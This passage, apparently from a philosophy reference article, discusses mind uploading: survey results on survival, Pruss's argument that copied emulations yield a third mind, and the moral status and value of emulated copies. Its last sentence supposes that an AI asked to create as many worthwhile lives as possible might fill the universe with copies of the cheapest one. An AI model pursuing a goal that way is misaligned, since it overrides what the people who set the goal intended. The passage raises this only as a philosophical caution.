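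The 2020 survey also asked philosophers about uploading, in a question that PhilPapers' *Survey questions* words as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27 per cent towards survival. They were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40 per cent choosing death and 35 per cent survival, though the samples for the two questions differed. Some of those who chose death for uploading may have doubted that an emulation would be conscious, in which case their answers are weak evidence of their views on identity. The survey did not ask whether the emulation would be a person.

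### Pruss's extra mind

Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalists cannot count minds correctly once somebody has copied one. His argument applies if the researchers run two emulations of Nora, A and B, in identical virtual houses, so that every part of A is always in the same state as the matching part of B.

1. A and B each have a mind, so there are two minds.
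2. We can treat each part of A and its match in B as a single larger part. This larger part is in a given state when both halves are in that state, and it is broken if they ever differ.
3. These larger parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of A do.
4. According to functionalism, anything with that pattern has a mind.

So A and B together form a third mind. Pruss thinks this is absurd, because copying one mind should give us two.

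A functionalist will probably object that A and B do not form a single system, since nothing that happens in A affects B. Pruss responds by tying their inputs together and their outputs together, so that neither can receive or do anything the other doesn't. If surgeons linked two people's eyes and muscles in this way, he says, they would not create a third person. He also imagines a watcher who will blow up both machines if they ever diverge, which would give the combined system a very obvious broken state. But it would be strange if the watcher's presence brought a mind into existence.

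The functionalist might instead say that A and B are one mind in two machines. Pruss replies that they could diverge tomorrow and would then plainly be two minds, but the number of minds today should not depend on what happens tomorrow.

Pruss shows that functionalists need a rule for deciding which parts belong to the same mind. They could borrow the cutting test from integrated information theory. Separating A from B would not change how their parts affect one another, even if their inputs and outputs were tied, because the ties join only their connections to the outside. Functionalists can adopt this rule without accepting the rest of the theory, but they then have to admit that the pattern alone was not enough to decide which parts belong to the same mind.

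He admits that his argument also assumes the systems are deterministic. Nora's brain is noisy and she lives in a different house from her emulation, so the two would stop matching almost at once. Two copies of a program could match forever if they ran in identical virtual worlds.

### What people would owe an emulation

In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status. They compare discrimination by material to discrimination by skin colour. Block and Seth could accept this principle, because it applies only to beings with the same experience, and they doubt that an emulation would have any experience. The principle does rule out the view that Nora's emulation suffers just as she does but its suffering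 counts for less because it happens in silicon.

Moral standing does not seem to depend on being human in the biological sense. It is wrong to torture a mouse for fun, and it would be wrong to torture Locke's parrot. Many people also think that the woman in a vegetative state has a right to care because she is a human being, whatever her abilities. Both views can be true, since being human might be enough for moral standing without being necessary for it. Someone might argue that we owe special loyalty to our own species, as we do to our families. But that would at most allow people to choose Nora over her emulation if they could not help both, and would not allow them to hurt the emulation.

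We may have to decide how to treat emulations before we know whether they feel anything. In "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014), Anders Sandberg recommends that researchers treat an emulation as if it could have any mental property its original had. An emulated mouse would get the same care as a real laboratory mouse, including painkillers, which might be easier to provide in software. Early human emulations worry him more, because a faulty scan could create someone confused or in distress. These precautions would waste some time and money if emulations feel nothing, but skipping them could mean torturing someone thousands of times if emulations do feel.

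If the emulation is somebody else, Nora can consent to the scan but not to what researchers later do to the emulation. It would wake up believing it had a home and a job, then learn that both belonged to Nora. The researchers could hardly claim to own the emulation just because they owned the computer.

Copying also makes it harder to compare the value of lives. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) assumes that emulations are conscious and imagines a dying woman, Alice, whose brain we can scan in time. We could run the same happy life of Alice many times on isolated computers, or run one life each for Alice, Bob and many other dying people. No run affects anything outside it, and no copy of Alice knows about the others. If each run has the same value and values add up, the two plans are equally good, and copying Alice is probably cheaper because it takes only one scan.

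Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He distinguishes a moderate view, on which repeating her life adds less value than giving someone else a life, from a stronger view, on which repeating it adds nothing. In support of the moderate view, it also seems unfair to give Alice every run and Bob none. One reason for the stronger view is that identical runs may amount to a single experience. Kent points out that if we split every wire in a computer lengthwise, it would be hard to say whether the machine was running Alice once or twice. Pruss raises a similar problem, but his worry is about counting too many minds.

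The stronger view has the troubling implication that someone who had tortured one emulation could run the same hour a million more times and do no further harm. Bostrom raised another difficulty in "Quantity of Experience" (2006). If the universe is large enough, every possible experience probably already occurs somewhere, so on this view preventing an agony here would not reduce the total amount of agony. The moderate view avoids both results if it discounts repeated happiness but not repeated pain, though it is not obvious what would justify treating them differently.

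The problem would remain even if the runs differed slightly. Suppose each Alice once sees a slightly different shade of red for a moment. If a million identical lives are worth little more than one, a million nearly identical lives can't be worth much more either. So anyone who discounts copies has to say how different two lives must be before both count in full, and Kent points out that the answer might apply to ants or sheep as well as to emulations. He would like people to settle this before asking an artificial intelligence to create as many worthwhile lives as possible, since it might find the life that takes the fewest resources to run and fill the universe with copies of it.
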